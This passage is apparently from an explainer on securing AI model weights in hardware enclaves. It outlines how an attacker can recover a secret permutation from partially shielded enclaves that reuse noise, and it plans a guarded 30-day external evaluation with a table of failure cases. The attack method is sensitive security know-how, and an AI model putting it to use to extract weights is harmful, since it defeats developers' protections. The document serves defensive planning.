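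2. The attacker submits (1, 0, 0). The enclave adds five times the pattern, which gives (6, 10, 20), and sends out (20, 6, 10). Noise alone would be (20, 5, 10), so the extra 1 is in second place. The enclave therefore moves the first number to second place.
3. The attacker does the same with (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and has the whole order.

The real attack works in the same way, with ten patterns and 14,336 numbers. Saini and colleagues recovered the secret order of one layer in the 8-billion-parameter model in about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a 405-billion-parameter model took about 100 minutes. The reconstructed 8-billion-parameter model was exactly as accurate as the original and ran at 240 tokens per second, while the protected version ran at 18. Using more noise patterns slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

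The researchers ran the attack on simulations of the published designs and assumed that the enclave itself was perfect. Partial shielding with reused noise can therefore expose the model even when the enclave has no flaw for a chip maker to repair. Large server enclaves that hold the whole model avoid this problem.

### A worked example

Suppose an outside institute wants to test an unreleased model with a trillion weights for 30 days. The developer could set up the test as follows:

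1. The model runs in processor and GPU enclaves at a facility that the developer and the institute guard together. The institute's staff work there.
2. The encrypted weights exist only on disks in that facility, with their own mark and a data key made for this test.
3. The key server stands in the same building and can't be reached from outside. It accepts only the listed machines, requires the newest patches and grants leases of 24 hours.
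4. Hardware outside the enclaves limits outbound data to 15 kilobits per second. This allows about 300 words per second, or 4.9 gigabytes over the whole test. Even at 0.1 bits per weight, the model would take up 12.5 gigabytes.
5. After the test, both parties watch the destruction of the disks.

The table shows how this arrangement copes with different failures:

| Failure | Result |
|---|---|
| A remote intruder uses an unknown flaw to read the weights | The intruder can't send out a complete model within 30 days |
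| Someone steals an attestation key | A forger outside can't reach the key server and doesn't have the encrypted file |
| Someone steals the data key | The key opens only the disks in the facility |
| A chip maker announces a flaw on day 10 | The model stops within a day, and the test waits for the fix |
| A researcher breaks the same processors in 2029 | There is no encrypted copy left to open, if both parties destroyed every disk |
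| Two insiders break the enclave together and smuggle out a disk | The model is lost, and the mark helps only if the copy turns up |
| Someone tampered with the rate limiter before delivery | A remote intruder may get the model out, so the developer might use two limiters from different suppliers |
| The institute trains another model on the answers | The limit reduces the amount of training data but can't prevent this |
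| A thief breaks into the developer's main network | The model is lost from there, whatever happens at the facility |

If the developer instead sent the same machines to the institute's building, the institute would control the guards, cables and disks. The leases and the mark would still work, but a hostile institute could attach a device to the memory, extract the key and open its own copy of the file.
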